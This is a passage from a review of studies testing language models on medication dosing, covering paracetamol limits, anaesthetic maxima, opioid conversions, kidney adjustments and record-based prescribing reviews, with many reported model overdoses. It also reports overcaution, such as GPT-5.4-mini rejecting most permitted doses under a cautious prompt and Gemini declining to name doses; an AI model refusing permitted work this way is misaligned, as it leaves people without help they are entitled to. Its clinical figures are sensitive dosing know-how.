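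A model can also apply one dose limit and miss another. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit question about taking 2,000 mg doses of paracetamol twice a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, approved this because the total of 4,000 mg was within the usual daily maximum, but it did not apply the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

Unit errors can be large. Laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre (µmol/L) or milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and 134 µmol/L equals about 1.5 mg/dL. Entering 134 into the Cockcroft–Gault equation as mg/dL gives an estimate of kidney function that is 1/88 of the correct value. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic grader to sort the mistakes that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, made on 940 medical calculations. The grader found 204 unit errors and 426 arithmetic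 errors.

Cautious wording can also make an earlier mistake harder to notice. After approving the 2,000 mg doses, GPT-4o-mini advised people with liver problems to consult a professional, but a reader with a healthy liver who followed the answer would still take twice the permitted single dose.

### When the question supplies the rule

Levin and colleagues gave nine questions to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards between June and August 2024. ChatGPT-4o and Claude (the paper gives its version as 3.0 in some places and 3.5 in others) answered all nine correctly. The nurses averaged 93%, and 83% of them got the hardest question right. Llama 3 8B, a small model, got six of the nine. Levin and colleagues call its three mistakes "reduction errors", which suggests the doses were too low. All three models now have newer replacements.

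Nine questions are too few to establish that a model is safe. A model that gets 28% of such questions wrong has about a 5% chance of answering all nine correctly. The speed comparison is even weaker. The nurses took 27 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of more than two hours, presumably because some left the survey open and came back later. The questions also supplied the figures, so the models needed almost no knowledge of the drugs.

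Local anaesthetics numb part of the body, but too much in the bloodstream can cause seizures and stop the heart. In *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (June 2024), Suppan, Fubini and colleagues described ten invented patients, once each, to ChatGPT-4.0, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini 1.0. They asked for the maximum safe dose of lidocaine, levobupivacaine or ropivacaine, alone or in a mixture, and the models had to supply the dosing rule themselves.

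The reference answers came from a strict set of rules. The calculation uses the patient's actual weight or ideal weight for their height, whichever is lower, up to 70 kg. It then cuts the dose by 20% for one risk factor, such as pregnancy, heart failure or age 70 and over, and by 30% for two or more. For example, a pregnant woman who is 160 cm tall and weighs 90 kg has an ideal weight of about 52 kg. At 3 mg of ropivacaine per kilogram, her maximum dose would be 157 mg, and the 20% cut for pregnancy lowers it to about 126 mg. Using her actual weight and leaving out the cut would give 270 mg, more than twice as much.

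ChatGPT exceeded the reference dose limit for nine of the ten patients. These overdoses averaged about three times the limit (198% above it). Copilot gave nine answers, six of which exceeded the limit. Gemini declined to name a dose for most patients. It gave three ranges, two of them entirely above the limit. The table shows the answers for five of the ten patients, each also expressed as a multiple of the limit.

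| Drug | Reference maximum | ChatGPT-4.0 | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ropivacaine | 165 mg | 165 mg (1.0) | 165 mg (1.0) |
| Levobupivacaine, in a mixture | 9 mL | 20.6 mL (2.3) | 10 mL (1.1) |
| Lidocaine, in a mixture | 40 mg | 270 mg (6.8) | 270 mg (6.8) |
| Levobupivacaine | 82.5 mg | 120 mg (1.5) | 150 mg (1.8) |
| Ropivacaine | 123.75 mg | 270 mg (2.2) | 33.75 mg (0.3) |

The overdoses exceeded the limit by 198% on average, with a range of 17% to 575%. A patient given 17% too much would probably notice nothing, but nearly seven times the limit of lidocaine could kill. The overdose count also excludes answers that are too low. Copilot's answer of 33.75 mg of ropivacaine counted as safe, though that dose might not numb a patient enough for surgery.

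Anaesthetists have no universally accepted rule for these doses, and many multiply a limit by the patient's weight. When Suppan and colleagues used actual weight alone as the reference, ChatGPT's overdose rate fell from 90% to 40% and Copilot's from 67% to 33%. Much of the original overdose rate therefore comes from the choice of a strict rule, but both chatbots still recommended overdoses under the lenient one. Two reviewers rated ChatGPT's general explanation of how to adjust for poor kidney function as good, but it failed to make that adjustment properly when calculating doses.

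OpenAI's chatbots scored 100% in one study and gave unsafe answers nine times in ten in another the same summer. The versions may have differed, but the tasks differed much more. The nurses' questions needed a multiplication and a division, while the anaesthetic questions required the model to choose the right weight, recall a limit and apply the right reductions before calculating.

### Giving the model a formula and a calculator

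MedCalc-Bench, a public test built on 55 medical calculators, helps separate these steps. It includes steroid and opioid conversions, but most of its questions concern other calculations, such as kidney function and risk scores, so its overall scores are only a rough guide to dosing. For calculators based on an equation, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference.

Krohn-Grimberghe added the calculator's formula to each question and changed nothing else. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 questions. Adding step-by-step instructions as well raised it by only another half a percentage point. Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong to GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model that could search and use tools, and it solved 140 of them. GPT-5.2-Thinking never attempted the other 902 questions,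 but assuming it would have solved them all, its estimated accuracy is about 95%, or 97% after allowing for faulty and ambiguous questions. OpenAI has since released newer models.

A model can also easily hand over the arithmetic by writing a short program, which a computer runs to get an exact result. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (Ming, Zhang and Wu, 2026) reports that this method raised the accuracy of three small, older models by 20 to 30 percentage points. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the right formula and had it write code. Arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 74 and formula errors from 757 to 170. Errors in reading values from the notes fell much less, from 301 to 237, because neither a formula nor code helps a model find the right blood result.

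Wang and colleagues also argue that the 5% tolerance overstates models' accuracy. They graded the formula, the values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, with much tighter limits on the arithmetic, and counted a case as correct only if all four passed. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that drop may come from the grading, since a language model did it and agreed with human experts only 78% of the time on whether the values were right. The stricter test is still useful, because a model that reaches the right dose with a wrong formula may get the dose wrong for a patient with a different weight or creatinine.

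Code can introduce errors of its own. In an October 2026 paper, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look up the rule for each of the 55 calculators and write a reusable program for it, while a smaller model read the patient notes. This combination scored 86.7%, close to the 86.2% they cite for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a programming tool. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without looking anything up or correcting them against examples, the programs gave the right answer only 74% of the time, even with perfect inputs.

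One of the remaining errors affects hydrocortisone. Because the program searched the steroid's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", and the longer word contains the shorter one, it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker steroid. It converted 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone to 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of the 6.03 mg in the answer key. For a patient on 20 mg of hydrocortisone a day, the same bug would give 0.6 mg of dexamethasone instead of 0.75 mg. Eight randomly chosen trial cases had not exposed the bug, and the program will make the same mistake every time it converts hydrocortisone.

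The answer key is also slightly off. The standard ratio of 20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone gives 6.11 mg, and the key's 6.03 mg comes from truncating 0.0375 to 0.037 before multiplying. A bigger problem is that experts disagree about the ratio, so the question has one right answer only because the test's makers chose a particular conversion table. By the potency that Hamidi and colleagues give dexamethasone, 20 mg of hydrocortisone equals only 0.25 to 0.33 mg of dexamethasone, which would put the faulty program's answer closer to the right dose than the key's.

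These tests also name the calculator or describe exactly what to compute, which a busy doctor may not do. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025 and since replaced, scored 61.3% on MedCalc-Bench with a programming tool, according to Krohn-Grimberghe's survey of published results. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) used vaguer requests and required models to find the inputs in a database of patient records. On this test, Opus 4.5 got 34% of the calculations right. Some of the 23 models tested tended not to use the calculators available to them.

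### Converting one opioid to another

Doctors sometimes switch a patient from one opioid painkiller to another because of side effects or poor pain relief. They convert the current daily dose to an equivalent amount of the new drug and then reduce it, because a patient who tolerates one opioid may tolerate another less well. *Beyond the Ladder*, a guide to treating acute pain, puts the usual reduction at 25% to 50%. For patients with established tolerance on a stable regimen, it suggests treating sudden pain with an initial extra dose of 10% to 15% of the daily total.

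For example, a patient who takes 90 mg of oral morphine a day needs to switch to oxycodone. *Comparison of ultrasound-guided quadratus lumborum block and other regional blocks* uses a common conversion, in which 1 mg of oxycodone equals 1.5 mg of oral morphine. Dividing 90 by 1.5 gives 60 mg of oxycodone a day. Cutting that by a third gives 40 mg, or 20 mg every 12 hours in a slow-release form. The extra dose for sudden pain is an eighth of the daily total, or 5 mg.

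The next table shows the same calculation for a model that treats the two drugs as equally strong and for one that multiplies by 1.5 instead of dividing.

| | Correct ratio | Drugs treated as equal | Ratio inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent oxycodone per day | 60 mg | 90 mg | 135 mg |
| After cutting by a third | 40 mg | 60 mg | 90 mg |
| Extra dose for sudden pain | 5 mg | 7.5 mg | 11.25 mg |
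| Multiple of the correct dose | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The ratio error multiplies every later figure by the same amount, so the safety reduction does not remove it. Treating the drugs as equal gives the patient 60 mg a day, the full equivalent dose with no allowance for lower tolerance. Inverting the ratio gives the patient 90 mg a day, 50% more than the full equivalent, and too much of an opioid can stop a person's breathing.

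Marton, Corpman and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*, tested 13 commercial models on converting doses between opioids. They compared each answer with a dose calculated from reference standards, using a tight tolerance band of 0.85 to 1.15 times the expected dose and a broad band of 0.6 to 1.7 times. For an expected dose of 60 mg, the tight band accepts 51 to 69 mg and the broad band accepts 36 to 102 mg. The broad band would accept the dose from a model that treats morphine and oxycodone as equally potent.

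Without help, the models generally gave few answers within the tight band. Marton and colleagues tested random doses equivalent to 5 to 120 mg of morphine a day and found that each model repeatedly gave similar wrong conversion ratios for a given pair of opioids. The ratios varied widely between pairs and between models. A doctor who asks the same model again will therefore tend to get the same wrong ratio. A second model may give a different answer, which would reveal a problem but not which answer is right.

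The answers also depended on how the researchers phrased the question. They worded each clinical scenario in four ways, and wording accounted for 76% of the variance in answers within a scenario. If a hypothetical model always answered 60 mg to one version and 90 mg to another, all the variance would come from the wording, but a doctor who repeated either version would get the same answer every time. Rephrasing the question is therefore a better test of such an answer than repeating it.

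Adding a reference table and an explanation of units to the prompt improved the results significantly. More than half of the 13 models then had a high proportion of their conversions to morphine equivalents inside the tight band. Some still fell short, so the calculation needs checking even when the prompt includes a table.

The table itself may be wrong. In its code for converting a fentanyl skin patch to morphine, MedCalc-Bench used a factor of 0.13, which Krohn-Grimberghe corrected to 2.4. With the correct factor, a patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour is equivalent to 60 mg of oral morphine a day, but with the wrong one it is equivalent to only 3.25 mg. A model that answered 60 mg could therefore be marked wrong. US tables have used 0.13 for fentanyl tablets that dissolve in the mouth, so somebody may have confused the two formulations.

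Hospitals do not always agree on an opioid conversion table. In the interview study *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals*, staff took their conversions from textbooks, phone apps or memory. One pharmacist described asking three doctors for the oral morphine equivalent of the same patch and getting three different figures. If two reputable tables differ by 20%, an answer that exactly matches one will fall outside a tight tolerance band around the other's figure.

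Tolerance bands show the size of an error better than a count of right and wrong answers, but they can still obscure whether the dose was too high or too low. For a feverish patient who needs 40 mg of hydrocortisone instead of the usual 20 mg, the broad band would accept anything from 24 to 68 mg, although the low end is far more dangerous. With opioids, the high end is usually the more urgent danger.

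The choice of measure can change whether an answer counts as acceptable. Copilot gave 10 mL of levobupivacaine against a maximum of 9 mL, which is inside the tight band, but the anaesthetic study counted it as an overdose. Its answer of 33.75 mg of ropivacaine is outside both bands, but the study counted it as safe. Across all the answers in that study, ChatGPT had one of ten inside the tight band and four inside the broad band, while Copilot had two of nine inside the tight band and three inside the broad band. A useful report would give the shares of answers that are too high and too low, and the worst error in each direction.

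### Whether another tablet is safe

DoseBench, a test built by Kousar and colleagues, contains 230 questions about whether an adult taking paracetamol or ibuprofen at home can have another dose yet. Of these, 145 came from Reddit. Two people labelled each question according to the rules on US packaging. "Yes" means the rules allow the dose, "no" means the dose would break a rule, and "ambiguous" usually means missing information could change the answer. The two labellers agreed on 222 of the 230 questions.

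Working out whether someone can take another dose takes more than one check. The label on Extra Strength Tylenol, a US brand of paracetamol, allows 1,000 mg every six hours and no more than 3,000 mg in 24 hours. Someone who took 1,000 mg at 8 am, 2 pm and 8 pm has waited six hours by 2 am, but a fourth dose then would bring the 24-hour total to 4,000 mg. The label doesn't allow that dose until 8 am, when the first one drops out of the 24-hour window.

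Kousar and colleagues asked eight models each question five times and took the most common answer. Accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while answering "no" to everything would score 49.6%. The table shows four of the models, the first two from 2024 and the other two from 2026.

| Model | Correct | Agreement between repeats | Forbidden doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
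| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 92.6% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 86.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 87.4% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 93.6% | 14.9% | 78.6% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved 55 of the 114 forbidden doses and Qwen approved 16. Qwen more often erred by refusing doses that the label allows, which may leave someone in pain for a few hours but will not poison them. GPT-5.6-terra approved 17 forbidden doses and rejected 55. It gave no clear yes or no on the other 42, mostly because it treated questions that the label could settle as if they lacked information.

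GPT-5.6-terra also gave the most consistent answers of the eight models, yet it was wrong on 45% of the questions. For every model, agreement between repeated answers to the same question was 25 to 40 percentage points higher than accuracy. Stated confidence was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-5.6-terra's confidence averaged 9.2 when it was right and 8.6 when it was wrong.

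Adding guidance to the prompt changed which errors the models made. When Kousar and colleagues added the facts from the packaging, accuracy rose for all eight models, with GPT-5.6-terra reaching 67%, but six of the eight became worse at recognising ambiguous questions. With a reminder to check the strength, the timing and any missing details, GPT-5.4-mini approved no forbidden doses, but it correctly answered only 31 of the 188 questions that had a definite answer. A chatbot that nearly always asks for more information is safe in one sense, but people may stop using it.

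Both of the 2026 models ran with their reasoning mode off, so they did not work through the problem at length before answering. That probably lowered their scores, because a question about several earlier doses requires such working. The results are a fair guide to how these models perform without extended reasoning, but may understate how they perform with it, and stronger models have appeared since.

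The US label is also stricter than British packs of 500 mg paracetamol tablets, which allow adults up to eight tablets, or 4,000 mg, in 24 hours. Advice that follows a British pack can therefore break the US rule. A dose falsely approved in DoseBench breaks the label rule but would not necessarily cause injury, so judging the severity of wrong doses requires separate evidence.

Kousar and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that extracted the drug, dose and timing from each question and applied the label rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. Most of its failures came from the timing, because people rarely describe their earlier doses in a form that a simple program can read. Language models can read such descriptions, but they may apply only some of the limits, as the approval of 2,000 mg at once shows.

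## Language models on doses that depend on the whole patient

The calculations in the previous section used rules that anyone could look up. With most real patients, someone first has to decide which rule applies and whether to change anything at all. Normand and colleagues gave a language model the records of real NHS patients. One was a 68-year-old man taking 5 mg of apixaban twice a day, whose creatinine was 135 µmol/L (about 1.5 mg/dL). The model flagged this as high and recommended a lower dose. But the rule for halving apixaban requires two of three conditions, and unless he weighs 60 kg or less, he meets only one. The right advice was to leave the dose unchanged, because a lower one would have protected him less against clots.

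Sometimes the patient needs a test before anyone can choose a dose. In another record, a 66-year-old woman had a blood sodium of 123 to 125 mmol/L (the normal minimum is about 135). The model answered that no action was needed. The clinician who checked its answers wanted several tests, including an early-morning cortisol level, the usual first test for adrenal insufficiency. If she has the condition, she is unlikely to get steroids until someone orders that test.

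Guidelines can also conflict, since most deal with one disease at a time. One patient had atrial fibrillation, heart failure and low blood pressure, and was taking several drugs that lower blood pressure. Stopping one of them was reasonable, but the model recommended stopping nebivolol, which was also keeping the patient's heart rate down. The clinician thought amlodipine would be safer to stop.

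### From a creatinine result to a dose

Kidney function is one example of a number that needs interpreting. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 25-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg. Her creatinine has doubled in a day, from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/dL, and she has passed no urine for 24 hours. She needs cefepime, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear and that can damage the nervous system if it builds up.

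The Cockcroft–Gault equation gives a creatinine clearance of (140 − 25) × 60 ÷ (72 × 3.0) × 0.85, or about 27 mL a minute. The US label for cefepime lists a dose for each range of kidney function. The table applies the label's doses to a severe infection for which a patient with healthy kidneys would get 2 g every 8 hours.

| Basis for the estimate | Clearance, mL/min | Label dose | Daily total |
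|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | Above 60 | 2 g every 8 hours | 6 g |
| Yesterday's creatinine | 54 | 2 g every 12 hours | 4 g |
| Today's creatinine | 27 | 2 g every 24 hours | 2 g |
| No urine for a day | Near zero | 1 g every 24 hours | 1 g |

The arithmetic in the third row is correct, but the dose is probably twice the right label dose. Cockcroft–Gault assumes that creatinine is steady, but it keeps rising for days after the kidneys stop working. Her true clearance is close to zero, so the last row fits her better. A specialist might still give a full first dose, because the amount needed to reach a useful level depends little on the kidneys. Too little antibiotic could let the infection kill her, and her kidneys may recover within days, so someone has to review the dose daily.

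### Six chatbots and three patients with failing kidneys

Between July and September 2025, six of the researchers each gave this case and two others to six chatbots, mostly using the free versions. The other two patients were children on continuous kidney replacement therapy, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock and also removes some of the drug. One was an 11-year-old who needed cefepime, and the other was a two-year-old with liver failure who needed meropenem, a related antibiotic.

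Hambrick and colleagues agreed beforehand on reference doses based on published research and their own experience. They counted a chatbot's answer as a full match if the dose, interval and infusion time were all the same as the reference, and as a partial match if only the total daily dose was the same. They also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. To measure consistency, each researcher gave one chatbot the same cases three times.

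| Chatbot | Agreement with the researchers' doses | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average spread on repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 50% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 108% |
| Copilot | 69% | 69% | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 469% |
| Gemini | 28% | 6% | 248% |

The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose, as a percentage of the lowest. ChatGPT's spread of 469% means its highest dose was, on average, nearly six times its lowest for the same patient and question. Claude's figure leaves out the times it declined to give a dose.

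Copilot twice recommended 4 to 6 g of cefepime a day for a young woman who was passing no urine. Those are the label doses for healthy kidneys and for her condition the day before.

Showing calculations was not a sign of accuracy. ChatGPT used equations for how the drug moves through the body in 15 of its 18 answers, and half its doses agreed with the reference. OpenEvidence never used these equations but cited real and relevant papers every time, and its doses agreed with the reference far more often. Finding the right paper seems to have helped more than calculating. However, the comparison favours OpenEvidence because the researchers took their reference doses largely from the same kind of paper.

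Claude's answer for the two-year-old shows that a wrong calculation can look convincing. It correctly worked out the machine's flow for a child of the stated size and used a published model of meropenem. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day without explaining how it reached that dose. The reference was 80 to 120 mg per kilogram, or 800 to 1,200 mg for this child. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers and ChatGPT in none, but a doctor can't tell from a general warning like Claude's which figure to doubt.

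The toddler's case also lists a body surface area of 0.3 square metres for a weight of 10 kg, which a careful adviser should have questioned. By the usual formula, she would have to be 32 cm tall. A more typical height of 85 cm gives 0.49 square metres, which would raise the machine's flow from about 1,390 to 2,250 mL an hour and remove the drug faster.

Nearly all the answers (98%) recommended measuring the drug level in the blood. That is good advice, but a blood test catches a wrong dose only after the patient has had some of it, and many hospitals cannot measure these antibiotics quickly. The percentages are rough because they come from only three cases, and newer models have replaced the versions tested. The differences between repeated answers are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on whose reference dose is right.

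### Kidney dosing for 100 older patients

*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), a study from Leipzig University, used patients who were more typical. The researchers took 100 older people who were discharged from a German rehabilitation ward in 2023 on at least five medicines, and 11 on average. In October 2024 they gave each patient's drug list and kidney function to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Scite, a chatbot for scientific literature. They asked whether any dose should change and requested sources.

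The researchers asked every question in English and German, then repeated them all eight days later, for a total of 1,600 answers. The models are now old. The paper also lists a version of GPT-4o dated 20 November 2024, three weeks after the tests ended, so it is unclear exactly which model answered.

The researchers devised a scale for the answers, the AI quality output score (AQUOS). It has nine items:

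- Five earn up to 4 points each: completeness, giving references, the suitability of those references, correct dose recommendations, and accurate dosing.
- One earns a single point for a disclaimer or a mention of professional advice, monitoring or the individual case.
- Three only deduct points, for unnecessary information, misused medical terms and poor wording.

The maximum score is 21 points. Only 8 points depend directly on the doses, and another 8 depend on the references. A complete answer could therefore score 13 points, or 62%, with every dose right but no references, or with good references but every dose wrong. ChatGPT's median of 76% in English, the highest of the four, does not mean that it got 76% of the doses right.

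Scores for ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite tended to fall as kidney function worsened, with correlations of −0.22, −0.26 and −0.36 respectively (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship). These trends were weak, with kidney function accounting for at most 13% of the variation in scores. Gemini scored poorly throughout and showed no clear trend. Only 8 of the 100 patients had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure, so the study included few of the patients who matter most for this question. Scores also tended to be lower for patients taking more drugs, but this correlation was statistically significant only for Scite, at −0.24.

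Possible harm correlated more strongly with kidney function, at 0.40 to 0.48 for the same three chatbots, though the average harm was mild. This may be partly because most doses can stay the same when the kidneys work well, so a chatbot that recommends no change by default will usually be right. Patients with poor kidney function need more changes, so the same default is more likely to leave a dangerous dose in place.

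Answers to English questions scored up to 4.8 percentage points (one point out of 21) higher than answers to German ones. Copilot's median was the same in both languages. For German doctors, the language gap matters less than the choice of chatbot, since Gemini's median in German was 43%.

Average scores barely changed between the two rounds, and the researchers call the answers highly reproducible. Hambrick and colleagues found large swings, but the two studies measured different things. Two answers can earn the same AQUOS while recommending different doses. Many of the Leipzig patients' drugs also needed no change, and "no change" is an easy answer to repeat. Even so, Gemini's marks for correct doses shifted by 17% between rounds when it was asked in English about patients on 10 to 14 drugs.

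The prompt left out the patient's weight, exact age and reason for taking each drug. Nobody can apply the apixaban rule without those details, so the best reply is to ask for them. The researchers accept this limit and say they wanted to imitate a short query from a busy doctor. One pharmacist, who knew which chatbot had written each answer, scored the answers mainly against a German dosing database and official product information.

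The kidney figure can also mislead, because laboratories usually report a filtration rate estimated with an equation other than Cockcroft–Gault and adjusted to a standard body size. The 82-year-old woman in the first section, with a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL and a weight of 58 kg, would have a laboratory result of about 50, while Cockcroft–Gault gave her 36. If a drug label lowers the dose below 45 mL a minute, she would need the lower dose according to Cockcroft–Gault but not according to the laboratory result.

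### Whole medical records

Normand and colleagues gave the model much more information and asked it for less specific help. Their records covered 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. From a test set of 200,000, they selected three groups of 100 patients. The first group met at least one standard indicator of risky prescribing, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. The second met none but resembled the first in age, sex, number of medicines and recent contact with the practice. The third also met none, and the model had flagged half of its members. The researchers then dropped 23 records with poor data, leaving 277.

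The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, which they could run inside the secure NHS data system because OpenAI had released it in August 2025 for anyone to download. A clinician with expertise in medication safety judged the model's answers.

| Patients whose records showed a problem needing action | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All such patients | 206 | 100% |
| The model flagged something | 206 | 100% |
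| It also identified every problem correctly | 121 | 59% |
| It also proposed the right fix | 71 | 34% |

The model flagged a problem in every patient who had one, but gave a fully correct answer for only a third of them. In another 46 patients, it identified every problem and proposed a partly correct fix. The paper's headline figure is higher, at 46.9%, because it also counts 59 patients who needed no action and for whom the model correctly proposed none. The model raised a false alarm for the other 12 patients who needed no action.

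The perfect detection rate is probably too high. The clinician read the model's answer during the review, which makes it easier to agree and harder to spot a problem the model missed. The researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. It flagged the same patients again 96.4% of the time, but patients it had not flagged stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. At those rates, another run would miss about 7 of the 206 patients with a problem and raise about 26 false alarms instead of 12.

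The model flagged 46% of patients who met none of the risk indicators. In a practice with 10,000 such adults, that would be about 4,600 people to review. The clinician reviewed a sample of these flagged patients and agreed that 90% needed action, which implies that two in five apparently low-risk adults have a prescribing problem. The clinician had read the model's argument first, which may explain some of that agreement.

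### Why the proposed fixes were wrong

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting before getting the facts | 51 | Withholding methotrexate, a specialist's drug, without asking the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
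| Misunderstanding how UK care works | 30 | Stopping a 1.25 mg ramipril tablet that a patient took with a 2.5 mg one to make 3.75 mg |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Giving 20 mg as the maximum dose of citalopram for a 49-year-old, when it is 40 mg |
| Taking an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it over several weeks |

Wrong facts caused only 14% of the failures. A drug reference would have corrected the citalopram limit, but it would not have included what the 80-year-old wanted from treatment.

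Several mistakes came from assuming that patients took everything listed in their records. A pregnant woman had two venlafaxine prescriptions, one for 225 mg once a day and one for 150 mg twice a day. The model added them to get 525 mg a day and recommended stopping both. The first prescription had replaced the second, and according to her record she was not taking them together.

The model found no insulin in the record of a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and recommended starting it urgently. She must already have been getting insulin, probably from a hospital, since people with type 1 diabetes cannot live without it. A doctor who followed the advice could have given her a second supply. A hospital prescription for hydrocortisone could be missing from a GP record in the same way.

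Some of the failures reflect the instructions. The researchers told the model to name a definite action, so "Stop diltiazem" counted as an answer but a suggestion to review the heart medicines did not. They wanted to avoid repeated advice to see a doctor, and they acknowledge that this requirement may have encouraged overconfidence. The model also could not ask questions, look anything up or read free-text notes. But the researchers had warned it that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose, and it still mistook such pairs for errors.

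A clinician judged that 48% of the failures would have caused no harm if someone had followed the advice unchecked, 44% would have caused mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm. In the one failure that could have caused severe harm, the model recommended immediately stopping verapamil in a 76-year-old woman with heart failure, without finding out why she was taking it. The researchers point out that reviews of long-term medicines carry less risk of severe harm than emergency prescribing.

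The answers were worse for more complicated patients, with average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Extra medical training did not make up for a weaker model. MedGemma, a Google model adapted for medicine, scored 0.24 on a separate automatic scale, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary version and 0.46 for gpt-oss-120b. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its score slightly because it raised more false alarms.

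Advice can also follow guidelines and still be bad for the patient. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covered 16 clinics in Kenya in 2024. The system's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of records, but physicians found an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8% of them.

### Transplant and intensive care

People with a transplanted kidney take drugs such as tacrolimus to stop their immune system from rejecting it. Too little tacrolimus can lead to rejection, and too much can damage the kidney. The antifungal fluconazole slows the breakdown of tacrolimus. If it doubles a patient's blood level from 8 to 16 ng/mL, halving the tacrolimus dose brings the level back to 8. A model that gets the direction of the interaction wrong might recommend 50% more tacrolimus, which would raise the level to 24.

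*Can we trust chatbots for tacrolimus?* (Kudaş, 2026) tested four models on 150 factual questions about transplant drugs in November 2025, with web search turned off. Two transplant pharmacists and a transplant physician scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-5.1 gave a correct and usable answer to 91.3% of the questions, GPT-4.1 to 87.3%, Claude to 86.7% and Gemini to 85.3%. Factual errors made up 1.3% of GPT-5.1's answers, 2.7% of Gemini's, and 4.7% each of GPT-4.1's and Claude's. These errors included wrong interaction directions and wrong target levels. The remaining answers were safe but vague, such as advice to monitor drug levels without saying whether they would rise or fall. On dosing and monitoring, the models scored between 81% and 89%.

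There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Each model answered 150 questions, but the results by topic add up to 148 questions for two models and 152 for the other two. GPT-4.1 has 131 correct answers in the overall results and 133 in the results by topic. The paper also calls GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 "simulated next-generation models", although OpenAI had released both by then. The questions concern drugs in general, so a high score would not show that a model can manage a particular transplant patient.

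In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025), Chase, Most and colleagues gave four models detailed descriptions of seven intensive care patients and asked them to write each patient's complete drug list. Seven critical care pharmacists, who did not know which model had written which list, then decided which drugs to keep and whether anything on the list could kill the patient. The tests were run in the fall of 2023, so the results are out of date.

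| Model | Drugs the pharmacists would keep | Judgements that a list contained life-threatening advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 8 of 49 (16%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 19 of 49 (39%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 55% | 14 of 49 (29%) |
| Claude 2 | 55% | 28 of 49 (57%) |

The pharmacists often disagreed about how dangerous the recommendations were. They judged GPT-4's recommendations life-threatening eight times, always for the same three patients. If all seven pharmacists had judged the recommendations for those three patients life-threatening, there would have been 21 such judgements.

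Other errors were hard to dispute. For a patient with dangerously high pressure inside the skull, one model recommended 250 mL of very concentrated salt solution, when the usual dose is 30 mL. The models also did poorly at adjusting doses for poor kidney function. GPT-3.5 correctly identified sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but recommended the standard 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, which the patient had already received. Repeating that dose would give a 70 kg patient another 2.1 litres.

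GPT-4 was inconsistent about steroids in septic shock, a severe drop in blood pressure caused by infection. It added stress-dose steroids for a patient who needed one drug to keep blood pressure up, but not for another who needed two. Needing a second drug usually means the shock is worse, so if only one of these patients should have received steroids, it was probably the one on two drugs.

### Why some studies find that models match pharmacists

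Chinese rules require a pharmacist to review every prescription before the patient gets the drug. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* describes daily workloads of hundreds to thousands of prescriptions. Yang and colleagues gave 27 hospital pharmacists in China a two-hour, closed-book test of 100 questions on prescription review, and gave the same questions to 18 models, most of them from the first half of 2025.

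| Type of question | Pharmacists | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer out of five (51 questions) | 83–90% | 94% (Grok 4) |
| Several right answers (10 questions) | 20–23% | 80% (Qwen3-235B) |
| Short written answer (39 questions) | 25–32% of the marks | 43% of the marks (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The ranges cover the averages for three grades of pharmacist. The widest gap, in the middle row, rests on only ten questions.

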